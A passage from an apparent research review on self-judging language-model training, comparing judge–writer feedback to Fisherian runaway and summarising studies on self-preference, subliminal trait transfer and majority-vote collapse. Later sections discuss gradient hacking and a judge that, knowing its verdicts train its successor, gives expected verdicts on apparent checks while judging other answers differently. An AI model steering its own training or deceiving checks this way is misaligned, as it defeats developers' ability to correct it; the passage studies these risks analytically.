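Neither bias necessarily affects self-judged training. In Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding experiment, the model scored its answers under a separate prompt, so they did not appear as its own earlier turn. If a judge gives the same bonus to everything it wrote, the bonus cancels out, because training compares the model's answers only with one another. Self-preference can still matter if some answers are more typical of the model than others. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues raise this possibility for their moral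 arguments, since a judge that shares the writer's weights may favour familiar text.

### Why a constant bias is not a growing preference

Suppose a judge chooses its own answers over equally good ones from another model 60% of the time, both before and after a round of training. Its self-preference is the same, but if its answers have grown from 200 words to 300, its preference for length may have changed, because the text it favours is now longer. Detecting this would require testing the judge on the same texts before and after training. Studies of self-preference seldom do so, because each judge compares its own current answers with another model's.

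A preference that only follows the model's writing would not cause runaway either. If the model's answers are typically 300 words long, a judge that favours typical answers would choose one of 300 words over one of 400, which would hold length steady. Length would run away only if the judge favoured longer answers than the model usually writes.

Self-preference does not seem to grow during ordinary post-training. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more often a model chose its own answers than a panel of three other models chose them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the excess was 25.6 percentage points before post-training and 0.2 points after it. The bias was no worse after post-training in the other models compared. The comparison is imperfect, because the models without post-training needed two worked examples in the prompt before they could judge.

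Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama model and a Qwen model on the same data. The excess was 2.1 points for Llama and 1.1 for Qwen, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions that Meta and Alibaba had post-trained separately. Rewriting both models' answers in a common style also reduced the bias. Self-preference therefore depends partly on how distinctive a model's style is, which can change even if the judge's criteria stay the same.

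### Two model families followed through training

In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had models from different stages of training judge the same texts. Post-training tends to make a model's writing more predictable, and they wanted to know whether it also makes the model favour predictable writing when judging. They studied two open families of models with 7 billion weights, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. At each stage of training, the model wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, such as one about the last phone call ever made, and judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other family.

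Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how predictable each story was by running it through another model and recording the probability that model gave to each actual next token. A story's surprise score is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, so predictable stories have low scores. With the OLMo-2 base model as the scorer, the score for Zephyr's stories fell from 2.105 to 1.581 after Zephyr's first stage of post-training, which means the typical probability of the next token rose from about 12% to 21%.

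For the judging, they recorded the probability that a model would choose each story, averaged over both display orders. They then fitted the formula

probability of choosing a story = a + b × (difference in surprise) + c × (difference in log length)

Each difference is the story's value minus its rival's. A negative b means the judge favours the more predictable of two equally long stories, and a positive c means it favours the longer of two equally predictable ones. The table shows how writing and judging changed.

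| Stage of training | Surprise of its stories to the other family's base model | b, when asked which story is better | c, when asked which story is more creative |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base model | 1.915 | −0.057 | +0.005 |
| OLMo-2, after imitation | 9.2% lower | −0.048 | +0.078 |
| OLMo-2, after DPO | 7.0% lower | −0.064 | +0.102 |
| OLMo-2, final | 7.7% lower | −0.069 | +0.108 |
| Zephyr, base model | 2.105 | +0.024 | +0.121 |
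| Zephyr, after imitation | 24.9% lower | +0.023 | +0.131 |
| Zephyr, after DPO (final) | 24.0% lower | +0.076 | +0.202 |

The writing clearly became more predictable, but the preference for predictable writing hardly changed. In an average pair judged by OLMo-2, the stories' surprise scores differed by 0.40. With that difference, the base model would choose the more predictable story about 2.3 percentage points more often than if the two were equally predictable, and the final model about 2.8 points more often. That half-point increase could easily be due to chance. Zephyr's estimated preference shifted away from predictable stories.

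The data still don't rule out some growth. Nik Khah and Bahreini's one-sided 95% upper bounds on that growth were 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 points on the widest pairs. The OLMo-2 base model's preference for predictable stories was about 2.6 points on an average pair, so it could have doubled without the study detecting it.

The results are also hard to interpret because every pair combined stories from two stages of training. Later stories were usually more predictable, so a preference for predictability is hard to distinguish from a preference for whatever else got better or worse during training. When the researchers adjusted for stage in a subset of pairs, several estimates changed sign. They therefore claim only that the feared growth did not appear, and make no claim about which way the judges lean.

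They tried to solve this problem by generating both predictable and unpredictable stories with the same model. Asking Zephyr for improbable stories did not make them less predictable. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, made the stories less predictable, but some stopped making sense. In one, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, has not existed for centuries. A judge might reject such stories because they are incoherent rather than because they are unpredictable.

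### Preferences that did change

Other preferences changed more. When asked which story was more creative, judges in both families preferred longer stories more strongly after training, as the table shows. They also became more sensitive to display order, as the DeepMind judge of moral arguments did. Swapping the two stories changed OLMo-2's probability of choosing a given story by 15 points on average before training and by 37 afterwards. For Zephyr, the average change rose from 15 to 21 points.

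However, the trained models were poor judges of creativity. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested every judge by pairing stories with copies whose words were in random order. When asked which was more creative, the base models chose the real story 95% and 88% of the time, but the trained models chose it only 13% to 48% of the time, and one mostly chose the scrambled text. When asked which was better, every model chose the real story at least 88% of the time, so the answers to that question are more reliable.

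Post-training changed both families' preferences for length considerably, but in opposite directions. Zephyr's coefficient for length rose from +0.071 to +0.175, while OLMo-2's fell from −0.069 to −0.158, so OLMo-2 came to favour shorter stories more strongly. The study cannot show whether these changes followed the models' own writing, partly because it cut every story off at 220 tokens.

The data used to train a judge may explain some of the difference. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, which score answers but don't write them. An older one favoured wordy answers to mathematics questions. The developers of several newer ones had chosen training data to remove this bias, and those models penalised wordy answers so heavily that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. A preference for length can thus reverse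 without any writing, so a change in a self-judging model's preference doesn't prove that its writing caused the change.

The twin study is also limited to two families of small models and ten prompts. No judge read stories by its own family, so the study tests for a general taste for predictable writing but not for a model's preference for its own habits. It also examined ordinary post-training rather than self-judged training, where even a slight preference could affect the writing repeatedly.

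Because the weights are shared, training a model to judge can also change how it writes. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) trained a model with 3 billion weights to write programs. In one run, they also trained the same small set of weights to choose the better of two programs and to repair faulty ones. After five rounds, the resulting model was about 34 times as far from the original, measured by KL divergence, as a model trained only to write. It also solved slightly fewer unfamiliar problems, 77.1% compared with 79.6%. But most of the extra training was on repairs, with comparisons given a twentieth of the weight. Batjargal and Tomuro also did not measure which programs the model favoured as a judge, so the experiment is better evidence that extra tasks can disturb writing than that writing and taste are coupled.

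A link between how well models write and how well they judge is easier to find than a link between a model's taste and its writing. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) builds on evidence that more capable models tend to be better judges, and proposes using their judging to estimate how well they write. But two models could be equally good at both tasks and still differ in whether they favour long answers.

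### How training on one thing changes another

Breeders have long known that selecting for one trait can change another, and they call the change a correlated response. The general rule is that, in one generation,

change in a trait = genetic covariance between the trait and relative fitness

Relative fitness is an individual's number of surviving offspring divided by the population's average. *The ‘algebra of evolution’* sets out this rule. *How does contemporary selection shape oak phenotypes?* points out that it includes changes due to selection on other traits. The growth of the hens' preference in Lande's model is one example.

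Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, derived a similar formula for one step of GRPO. Let y be some preference of the model in training, such as how much more likely it is to name elephants than tigers as its favourite animal. The model writes N answers, and a judge scores them. To a first approximation,

change in y ≈ η × sum of (A × k) = η × N × covariance between A and k

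A is the score GRPO gives an answer relative to the others in its group, and η sets the step size. For each answer, k measures how much the preference would strengthen, as a side effect, if training made that answer more likely. It is a property of the model in training and doesn't depend on the judge. The sum equals N times the covariance because the scores in each group average zero.

Suppose the model writes four answers with scores of +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. If k is 0.3 for the best answer and −0.1 for the worst, the sum is 1.4 × 0.3 + 1.4 × 0.1, or 0.56, and the preference strengthens. If k is 0.3 for both, the sum is 0. Making the best answer more likely and the worst less likely then leaves the preference unchanged, even though the judge had a clear favourite.

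This can happen even if the answers never mention elephants. A list of numbers can have a positive k because the same weights affect both the numbers and the choice of animal. The preference then changes without being rewarded, as a hen's preference does in Lande's model.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law*, shows that natural selection and many learning algorithms share one mathematical form. In a population, the response to selection depends on the covariance of traits among individuals. For a single set of weights, a different measure of how the parameters are related replaces this covariance. Frank describes the result as a way to divide change into parts, and it does not predict their sizes.

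The comparison also shouldn't be read too literally. *Price's equation made clear* explains that selection can always be written as a covariance, but that not every covariance describes selection. The covariance in Kim and Choi's formula is calculated over sampled answers, which have no offspring. The two cases are similar in that selecting something associated with a preference can change the preference.

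### Learning a favourite animal from nonsense

In earlier experiments on subliminal learning, a model acquired a trait from another model's output even though the trait was not visible there. For instance, a model trained on number sequences written by a model that favoured owls might come to favour owls. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, found that a judge's choices could have a similar effect. Their student model wrote the number sequences itself, and a judge whose prompt said it loved cats, lions or pandas chose which ones to reinforce. The student's preference shifted towards the judge's animal, and in some cases the shift was stronger after a second round. The judge did not change between rounds, so the stronger effect came from repeated selection under a fixed preference.

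Kim and Choi studied this effect in GRPO, using two small students, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. Each student wrote lists of invented words or of numbers such as 4.27. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model that favoured a particular animal because of either its prompt or earlier fine-tuning. It scored each list by the log-probability that it would have written that list itself. Students never saw anything the judge wrote, and the rules for valid lists excluded the animals' names.

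Most of what the students learned had nothing to do with animals, so Kim and Choi trained them in pairs. The two students in a pair started with the same weights and prompts, but their judges favoured different animals, such as elephants and tigers. After 80 steps, the researchers compared how likely each student was to name each animal as its favourite. Anything that both judges rewarded equally should largely cancel out of this comparison.

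The tests covered 48 combinations of student, type of list, type of judge and pair of animals. Two combinations produced too few valid lists to use. In 17 of the others, the students' preferences differed in the direction of their judges' preferences, at a false-discovery rate of 5%. Six of the 17 involved only numbers. Another combination narrowly missed the threshold. The remaining results don't rule out a smaller effect, because most combinations had only 8 to 24 pairs of runs.

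The shifts were small. Typically, the ratio between the probabilities of the two animals' names was about 1.07 times as high in one student as in the other. If the second student gave both names equal probability, the first would give its judge's animal about 51.7% of their combined probability. When Kim and Choi sampled answers in 12 combinations, the students' choices of animal shifted in only two, which could be chance given the number of tests.

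Another experiment shows that the judges' different preferences caused the effect. In two combinations, Kim and Choi gave both students the average of the two judges' scores. The students' policies moved as far from their starting point as before, but the students' preferences for the animals no longer differed.

The lists carried the preference in rather accidental ways. Judges gave higher scores to invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and each animal's name in the prompt also shifted the judge towards larger or smaller numbers. Transfer didn't require the judge to like the animal. When the researchers changed the wording of the prompt in six combinations, transfer occurred in five if the judge "loved" the animal, three if it "hated" the animal and two if the prompt only mentioned having read about it. The student may therefore be learning an association with a word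 more than a preference in the ordinary sense.

The formula helps explain why some combinations produced transfer and others did not. Across 35 combinations, transfer tended to be greater when the judges' scores were better aligned with k at the start, with a correlation of 0.49. But k changes as the weights change. In some runs the alignment appeared only during training, and in others it reversed. The covariance was therefore far from constant, unlike the one in Lande's equations.

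### Judges from other models, and judges that favour rudeness

The transfer depended on a close match between judge and student. When Kim and Choi used a judge from the other model family, none of the 46 usable combinations met their threshold. Larger judges, with 8 billion weights, also failed in all 16 combinations, even when they came from the student's own family. These judges' scores still reflected their favourite animals, but the judges favoured different lists from those the student's own judge favoured. Their animal-related scores correlated at most 0.12 with that judge's scores.

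This matters for self-judging because a judge that shares the policy's weights is as close as any judge can get to the favourable condition in this experiment. A separate judge might reward the same visible qualities but pass on fewer of its own incidental preferences.

Kim and Choi then replaced the animals with styles of behaviour. In each pair of runs, one judge's prompt said that the judge loved being rude, harsh or persuasive, and the other judge's prompt was about being polite, gentle or neutral. The students again wrote only invented words or numbers, in 12 combinations with 40 pairs of runs each. By the end of training, the students' descriptions of their own manner had shifted towards the judge's style in four combinations and away from it in two.

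The clearest shift was towards harshness, in Qwen students that wrote lists of invented words. A judge that favoured rudeness also shifted how these students described themselves, but the effect was no longer clear by the end. With lists of numbers, the students ended up describing themselves as more polite. Llama students showed no clear shift on either trait. Even where the students' preferred answers moved in the judge's direction, the change was at most about one percentage point. These results concern how the models described themselves, and Kim and Choi did not show that the students became noticeably ruder to users.

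The judges stayed fixed in all these experiments, so a student's new preference never influenced the scores of later lists and runaway could not occur. Kim and Choi showed that rewarding one kind of text can change a preference expressed elsewhere, which is one half of the loop. To test the other half, they would have to let the student judge the next round and see whether its small preference for elephants produced a larger one.

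### Weak coupling can escape notice

The results of the twin study and the subliminal experiments conflict less than they appear to. When two choices start out equally likely, a ratio of 1.07 shifts the probability by less than 2 percentage points. Nik Khah and Bahreini's upper bound for an average pair was 2.7 points, so they could have missed a shift that small. Kim and Choi could detect such small effects only because they trained many matched pairs of students. The comparison is only rough, because naming an animal and choosing a story are different tasks.

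The two studies also measured different preferences. Nik Khah and Bahreini looked for growth in a taste for predictable writing and found little or none. Kim and Choi found that coupling varied even between similar traits in the same model, so a preference for one animal might transfer while a preference for another did not. Finding no coupling for predictability is therefore weak evidence about coupling for length or forceful language. Likewise, a model that picks up a slight preference for elephants won't necessarily come to favour ever longer answers when it acts as a judge.

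Kim and Choi's formula could help researchers measure the preferences that matter for self-judging. Instead of a favourite animal, y could be how strongly a model, as judge, favours the longer of two otherwise equal answers. Researchers could sample and score some answers, then estimate how training on each would change that preference. A positive covariance would mean that the next update should strengthen the preference for length, and a negative one that it should weaken it. They would need to repeat the measurement during training because the covariance can change sign. None of the studies above measured this for length, which grew in several of the self-judging experiments.

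## When a self-judging model could run away, and where the comparison breaks

The table compares five cases in which a language model's writing changed during training. The trait grew in all five, but researchers did not show in any of them that the judge came to favour it more strongly.

| Case and trait | Did the trait grow? | Did the preference change? | Was the judge the policy itself? | What limited growth? |
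|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues: answer length | Yes, from 1,092 to 2,552 characters | Unknown for length | Yes | Training ended after two rounds |
| De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues: words such as "must" | Yes, by about one standard deviation | Unknown for these words, though the judge became less decisive | Yes | Training ended after 48 updates |
| Zhou: convincing wrong answers | Yes, the original judge accepted 89% instead of 65% | Unknown in the live judge | Yes | Almost every answer already passed |
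| OpenAI: goblins | Yes, over several releases | No change reported | No, a separate reward | OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data |
| Nik Khah and Bahreini: predictable stories | Yes, the final models' stories were 8% and 24% less surprising | Barely | No, each model judged the other family's stories | Unknown, but the change came almost entirely from the imitation stage |

Zhou's result is the best evidence for exploitation of a fixed preference, because the answers became more convincing to a judge that had not changed. The growth in answer length and in the use of "must" could have come from either a fixed or a growing preference.

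A trait can also grow when the reward doesn't target it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with another person's suggested answer in each prompt. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. A suggestion that is right half the time is better than a guess among four options, so rewarding correct answers also selected for deference.

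Soubki and colleagues call such a trait a hitchhiker and compare it to the widowbird's long tail, but the comparison is doubtful. In the field experiment they cite, males mated more after a researcher lengthened their tails, so the females were probably responding to the tails themselves.

### A model with two variables

A simplified version of Lande's equations shows when a self-judging model could run away. It is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers come from no experiment. In each round of training,

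change in t = h × (p − c·t)

change in p = k × (change in t) − m × (p − p0)

Here t is the trait, such as how far answers exceed their original length, and p is the judge's preference for more of it. The step size h reflects the amount of training in each round. The outside pressure against each unit of the trait, for instance from a length penalty, is c. The coupling k is how much the preference rises when the trait rises by one unit. Outside labels pull the preference back toward its original value, p0, and the anchor m is the fraction of the gap they close in each round.

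Suppose p0 is 1, c is 0.5 and h is 0.1, and training starts with t at 0 and p at 1. The push on the trait, p − c·t, is then 1, so the trait rises by 0.1 in the first round whatever the coupling k. If k is 0.6 and there is no anchor, the preference p rises by 0.06 while c·t rises by 0.05. The push therefore grows to 1.01 and keeps growing by 1% per round. If k is 0.2, the preference rises by only 0.02, and the push drops to 0.97.

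| Round | k = 0 | k = 0.2, no anchor | k = 0.6, no anchor | k = 0.6, m = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 3.3 |
| 200 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 63.2 | 1.2 |

Each cell gives the trait's value. With a fixed preference, the trait settles at 2, where the cost equals the preference. Weak coupling raises the end point to 3.33 without a runaway, while strong coupling makes the trait escalate. With strong coupling and an anchor, the trait overshoots to about 4.6 around round 65, drops to about 0.4 around round 165, and returns to 2 through shrinking swings.

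For small steps, runaway requires

h × (k − c) > m

Without an anchor, runaway requires k to exceed c, which is Lande's condition in different symbols. With k at 0.6, the left side is 0.01, so an anchor that closes 2% of the gap per round prevents runaway. One that closes 0.5% does not, and the swings grow. The amount of training between corrections also matters. If each round involved three times as much training but no more outside labels, the left side would be 0.03, and the 2% anchor would no longer prevent runaway.

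An effective anchor also hides the coupling in the long run. The system is in equilibrium only when the preference is back at p0, and the trait is then 2 for any k. A developer who looked only at the final model might conclude that the judge's preference had never moved.

Short experiments have a similar problem, and many self-judging experiments ran for only two to five rounds. After three rounds, the trait would be at 0.29 with a fixed preference and 0.30 in the runaway case, a difference that is easy to miss. In the runaway case, the preference would have risen from 1 to 1.18, so measuring it directly would reveal the coupling much sooner.

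### When the cost moves with the model

The model above measures the cost from a fixed starting point. If training instead measures it from the last round's model, the trait that has already accumulated costs nothing. The penalty then limits only the size of each step, and the first equation becomes

change in t = h × p

With a fixed preference of 1, the trait grows by 0.1 every round without limit, reaching 10 after 100 rounds. With a coupling of 0.2, which was too weak for runaway under a fixed cost, the preference grows by 2% per round and the trait reaches about 31 over the same 100 rounds. Without an anchor, any positive coupling produces accelerating growth.

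m must exceed h·k, which is 0.02 in this example, to prevent the acceleration. If m is 0.04, the preference levels off at 2, but the trait then grows by 0.2 per round indefinitely. An anchor can therefore stop the acceleration, but only a penalty with a fixed reference point can stop the growth.

Two common practices have this effect: resetting the reference for the KL penalty to the latest policy after each round, and penalising an answer only for being longer than others in its group. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used the second, but they also used a KL penalty with a fixed reference, which acted as a weak outside penalty. When the penalty moves with the policy, a fixed preference should produce steady growth. Accelerating growth would suggest that the preference is rising too, provided that the amount of training per round stays the same.

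### Shared weights instead of mating

In birds, mate choice tends to make the coupling positive, but shared weights don't guarantee this in a model. If an update that lengthens the model's answers also weakens its preference for length, k is negative and the growth slows itself down.

Using the same weights to write and to judge does not automatically make a model favour its own text. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports that, of 20 models tested, eight favoured their own output, nine disfavoured it and three showed no detectable bias. These measurements come from a single moment, so they don't show how a preference changes when the writing changes.

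A model can also become more familiar with a style without coming to prefer it. Nik Khah and Bahreini compared how surprising OLMo-2's stories were to the final model and to the base model. Stories written after the imitation stage were less surprising to the final model by 0.12 units of log-probability per token, and stories written after DPO by 0.57. Neither model had written these stories. Training had made the family's style more familiar to the final model, but when that model judged stories from the other family, its preference for predictable writing was barely stronger than the base model's.

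Giving the model and the judge separate weights removes the direct coupling but doesn't prevent the model from exploiting the judge. When Zhou trained a Qwen model against a Llama judge, the pass rate after training still exceeded accuracy by 40 percentage points.

Sharing weights can also be useful. *RecurSE* (2026) describes training a judge with a checker that audits its reasoning. When the checker shared the judge's weights and changed with it, the judge kept improving. When the checker was a frozen copy of the starting model, the judge stopped improving early. A separate checker with 27 billion weights did well on one difficult test, but the resulting judge scored 79.8% on a medical benchmark, compared with 85.9% when the weights were shared. In *J-Zero*, Chu and colleagues also found that a judge worked better when it changed with the solver than when it was frozen. Freezing the judge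 rules out runaway, but it can limit what the policy learns.

### One lineage, many answers

A bird population contains many hens with different preferences, and a preference spreads when the birds that carry it leave more descendants. A training run usually has one set of weights and therefore one judge at a time, so the judge's preference does not compete with others and changes only when an update alters the weights.

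Soubki and colleagues identify a different population in GRPO, made up of the possible answers, with each answer's share equal to its probability. Training makes some answers more common and others rarer, much as selection does with birds. But while a chick can inherit both a long tail and a preference for long tails, an answer can be long without carrying a preference for length. Nothing in this population corresponds to the genetic covariance between trait and preference, so k has to come from the network that produces the answers.

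The supply of variation differs too. *Beauty beacon* (2023) emphasises that a runaway needs males that differ, although choosy females tend to reduce these differences by favouring the same males. A language model produces new variation whenever it samples answers, but training can make those answers more and more alike.

*Value dynamics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a run in which the answers became so similar in the trait under selection that the trait stopped changing. Adding answers from the base model restored the differences, and the judge's choices began to shift the trait again. This was a single experiment, but it suggests that adding varied answers to stop a model's writing from becoming monotonous could also restart the growth of an unwanted trait.

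### Why training runs often drift the same way

Lande's equations amplify small initial differences, so two isolated populations could evolve in opposite directions. But training runs often drift in the same direction as each other. In the three runs by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, the use of words expressing necessity rose by 0.99 to 1.02 standard deviations. This close agreement is easiest to explain by a preference the model had from the start.

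But it is weak evidence against runaway, because all three runs began with the same model. A biologist who founded three populations with genetically identical birds would also expect them to evolve in similar directions. In the two-variable model, every run that starts with p at 1 and escalates moves upwards. Comparing models with different pretraining would be more informative, especially if some initially favoured long answers and others short ones.

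Identical starting models can change in opposite directions. *Value dynamics* reports runs that differed only in their random seed, and the trait increased in some and decreased in others. The difference came from the judge's agreement with the trait, meaning the correlation between its preferences and how strongly each answer showed the trait. This agreement drifted as training changed the answers.

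A judge with fixed weights can make runs diverge from nearly the same starting point, as Fisher's process does. Suppose the judge scores answers only on clarity. It will seem to favour risk if the risky answers in one batch happen to be clearer, and caution if the cautious answers are clearer in a later batch, although its scoring hasn't changed.

### Written criteria and developers who intervene

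Hens receive no instructions about what to choose, whereas a model judge usually has a list of criteria. The list stays the same from round to round, but the judge's preference can still shift, because training can change the weights that determine how it applies the list. In the experiment by Dash and colleagues, the checklist stayed the same, but the judge drifted towards answering "yes" to every item.

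Written criteria can also fail from the start. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues told their judge to ignore length, but it still favoured longer answers. A written rule therefore constrains a judge less than labels from outside the model, which show when the judge has applied the rule wrongly.

Developers can also change the process midway. They can raise c by strengthening a penalty, raise m by collecting more labels, or restore an earlier judge. Predators also limit peacocks' tails, but without foresight. An intervention still has to reach every place where the trait persists. OpenAI's fixes for the goblins, for example, came too late for GPT-5.5.

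### Majority votes and conformity

Some self-rewarding methods replace the judge with a vote. The model answers the same question several times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examines how such rewards reinforce confident mistakes.

Suppose the correct answer to a sum is 41, but six of ten attempts give 31 and the other four give 41. A majority vote rewards the wrong answers with 1 and the correct ones with 0, so every reward is the opposite of what it should be. A softer rule would reward each answer by the share of attempts that agree with it. The wrong answers would get 0.6 and the correct ones 0.4, which reduces the average error in the reward from 1 to 0.6. Both rules work well when most attempts are correct.

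Here the reward depends entirely on the model's own answers, so preference and trait are coupled as tightly as possible. But as in the convergence theorem of Fu and colleagues, the result resembles conformist transmission more than runaway. A vote between 31 and 41 can make the model certain of 31, but it won't move the answer past 31 to 21.

In a controlled experiment on arithmetic, Tan and colleagues varied how strongly the reward depended on the model's current answers. Tighter coupling strengthened learning when the majority answer was right and reinforced the error when it was wrong. They then loosened the coupling by basing the reward on the combined answers of several models. The resulting models did 6.2% better than the best other self-rewarding method tested. Here a small population of models weakened the coupling, which in birds depends on a population of differing individuals.

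Another way to break the loop is to hold the vote only once. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question before training began. If at least 20 agreed, that answer counted as correct for the rest of the run. Otherwise, training rewarded only "I don't know".

A confident mistake can still enter the key, but the model can't strengthen the vote for it later. None of the 18 runs with this method collapsed, and on harder questions their results were within 1.5 percentage points of those from training on the true answers. *RecurSE* reports that a model rewarded for agreeing with itself collapsed, but that model was learning to judge, so the comparison is only suggestive.

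### When a judge knows what its verdicts are for

A peahen cannot know how her choice will affect later generations, but a language model might know that its verdicts will train its successor, because the prompt mentions it or because the model learned about such methods in training. That knowledge probably matters little if the trait is a turn of phrase, but it could matter more if the trait is a disposition such as caution, because the model might choose answers to pass that disposition on.

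A judge that knows the purpose of its verdicts could stabilise a disposition or exaggerate it. If it aimed for a successor exactly as cautious as itself, it would reject both more and less cautious answers, and the trait would stay roughly constant. Caution would escalate only if the judge favoured more caution than its own answers show, and its successor favoured even more.

Anchoring the judge might be the greater difficulty. Outside labels can correct a preference that has drifted by accident, but a judge with an aim could learn to give the expected verdict on examples that look like checks while judging other answers differently. m would then appear high, even though the labels had little effect on the verdicts that mattered.

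*Value dynamics* describes experiments on dispositions, but they did not test the effect of this knowledge. Two models, with 4 billion and 7 billion weights, were first trained either to choose risky gambles or to write insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six answers per prompt, a judge picked the two it preferred, and the model trained on those two. The judge varied between runs, and in some it was the original base model.

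The expected effect of a judge's choices was the product of two measurements:

average of kept answers − average of all answers ≈ spread × agreement

Spread is the standard deviation of the trait among the six answers. If the spread is 0.3 and the judge's agreement with the trait is 0.5, the two answers the judge keeps should score about 0.15 higher on the trait than the average of all six. Multiplying spread by agreement is enough because the highest two of six values from a normal distribution average about one standard deviation above the mean. After training, the model's trait tended to move to about the average of the kept answers.

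A forecast using only first-round measurements predicted a run's endpoint with an average error of 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.431 for assuming no change. The forecast treated the judge's agreement as constant, so most of the change in these runs can be explained without a growing preference. The change also happened mostly in the first few rounds and then levelled off, unlike a runaway. However, much of the remaining error came from agreement that drifted during the run, so a growing preference could still have contributed in some runs.

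Researchers could test whether a model judges differently when it is told how its verdicts will be used. They could show it the same pairs of answers twice, telling it once that its choices will train its successor and once that nobody will use them. If the model favoured cautious answers more in the first case, the researchers could train a successor on each set of choices, then test how the two successors behave and which answers they favour as judges. Testing them as judges is essential because a more cautious successor might still judge exactly as its predecessor did.

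### Is runaway a form of gradient hacking?

A related idea in AI safety is gradient hacking, in which a model steers its own training to protect or promote a goal it has acquired. For example, it might perform worse whenever an update threatens that goal. In *Is Fisherian runaway gradient hacking?* (2022), Ryan Kidd considered whether peacocks offer a natural example.

Kidd concluded that they do not, because nothing in Fisher's process deliberately chooses long tails as a goal. But he saw a useful resemblance. Natural selection acts on slow and noisy feedback about which males are fittest, while a hen can see a tail at once. Her preference can keep tails long even when shorter ones would help males survive. Similarly, a goal inside a model might hide the benefits of the updates that its developers want.

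Kidd noted two differences besides the lack of a deliberate choice. Ordinary training has no population, and evolution is probably noisier and more likely to get stuck at a poor solution. He still suggested that training could produce something like gradient hacking even if no model plans it. He also warned against assuming that a common trait must be useful.

He advised making the outside pressure stronger than the internal one. In the two-variable model, the outside pressure also has to stay stronger as the trait grows, which requires c to exceed k if there is no anchor.

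A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post objected that the feedback should be negative. Suppose a tail length of 0 is best for survival and most hens favour 0.5. Sons with tails of 0.5 would be the most attractive, but sons with slightly shorter tails would survive better. A hen therefore does best to choose a mate with a tail length between 0 and 0.5, so the favourite length should shrink over the generations.

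One reply to this objection was that longer tails might still indicate fitness over the range of tails that hens actually encounter. The same response also suggested that strong selection for longer tails might carry the preference past the useful point for several generations before the disadvantages counteracted this. The objector accepted that such an overshoot was possible but argued that selection would then favour hens that stopped preferring longer tails.

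In Lande's model there is a different answer to the objection, which rests on the assumption that a preference spreads only if it leads a hen to the best possible sons. In the model, a preference spreads through its genetic association with the trait. The objection is stronger when each hen has a favourite length or when choosing a mate reduces a hen's survival or reproduction.

Another commenter suggested that a long-tailed mate is a good choice because his daughters inherit his vigour without having to carry the tail. This is a version of the good-genes explanation, and it works only if long-tailed males are more vigorous.

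A self-judging model has a more direct influence on its training than any mechanism Kidd described, because its verdicts are the reward. It could discourage an update by scoring the unwanted answers lower, without having to perform badly on purpose. Whether this counts as gradient hacking depends on whether the model does it to protect a goal. A preference for length that strengthens as a side effect of training could cause a runaway without such a goal.

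### What exactly goes wrong in a runaway?

Something seems clearly wrong when birds find a trait attractive only because other birds do. *Fisherian runaway as a decision theoretic problem*, an Alignment Forum post, finds that the most natural definitions of the mistake fail.

Requiring hens to choose fitness instead of looks would not rule out a male with an attractive tail, because biological fitness is the expected number of offspring and he has more of them. A "real" fitness that excludes success in attracting mates is hard to define, because a male also attracts a mate by building a nest or bringing food, and both are useful to her and her young.

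Another possible standard is what would be best for the group, but this would count against both ornaments and fights between horned males. Ornaments help one male by putting another at a disadvantage, so a group that ignored them could be better off. The same reasoning applies to the fights, even though the winner's advantage there doesn't depend on anybody's taste.

The group standard can also fail to identify a single best outcome. Imagine a gene that gives its carriers green beards and makes them attack everyone without a green beard, and another gene that does the same with blue beards. A few individuals of either type could not take over a population of the other, so both populations would count as optimal.

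For language models, the mistake is easy to define when a task has an outside standard. An incorrect sum is still incorrect even if every judge accepts it. For an essay, people have to supply the standard, and their tastes may shift as they read more model-written text. A judge that changes with them might be adapting to what they want, even if the original labellers would have found its verdicts strange.

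### Scoring every round's answers with every round's judge

The competing explanations predict different results in one experiment. After each round of training, researchers would save the model and a sample of its answers, then have every saved model judge every set of answers. The table illustrates this for two rounds, using invented average scores out of ten and two possible outcomes for the judge after training.

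| Judge | Answers before training | Answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Trained model, if it has become more generous | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Trained model, if its preference has grown | 6.0 | 7.5 |

In a self-judging run, the visible score would rise from 6.0 to 7.5 whether the judge had become more lenient overall or had come to favour something about how the model now writes. The original judge scores the new answers 1.0 higher than the old ones, so that part of the rise comes from the writing, and the other 0.5 comes from changes in the judge. A more lenient judge would also add 0.5 to the old answers, while one that favours the new writing would add it only to the new answers.

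Soubki and colleagues derive a formula for GRPO that divides the change in the same way. It is the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a population's average changes:

change in average s = covariance of w and s + average of (w × change in s)

Here s is an answer's score, and w is how many times as likely the answer has become. Both the covariance and the average are taken over the old model's answers. The covariance measures the effect of some answers becoming more common, which is 1.0 in the example. The last term measures the effect of the same answers receiving different scores, which is 0.5. Soubki and colleagues kept their scoring rules fixed, so this term was zero in their experiments. If s is a self-judging model's verdict, the term measures how much its judging has changed.

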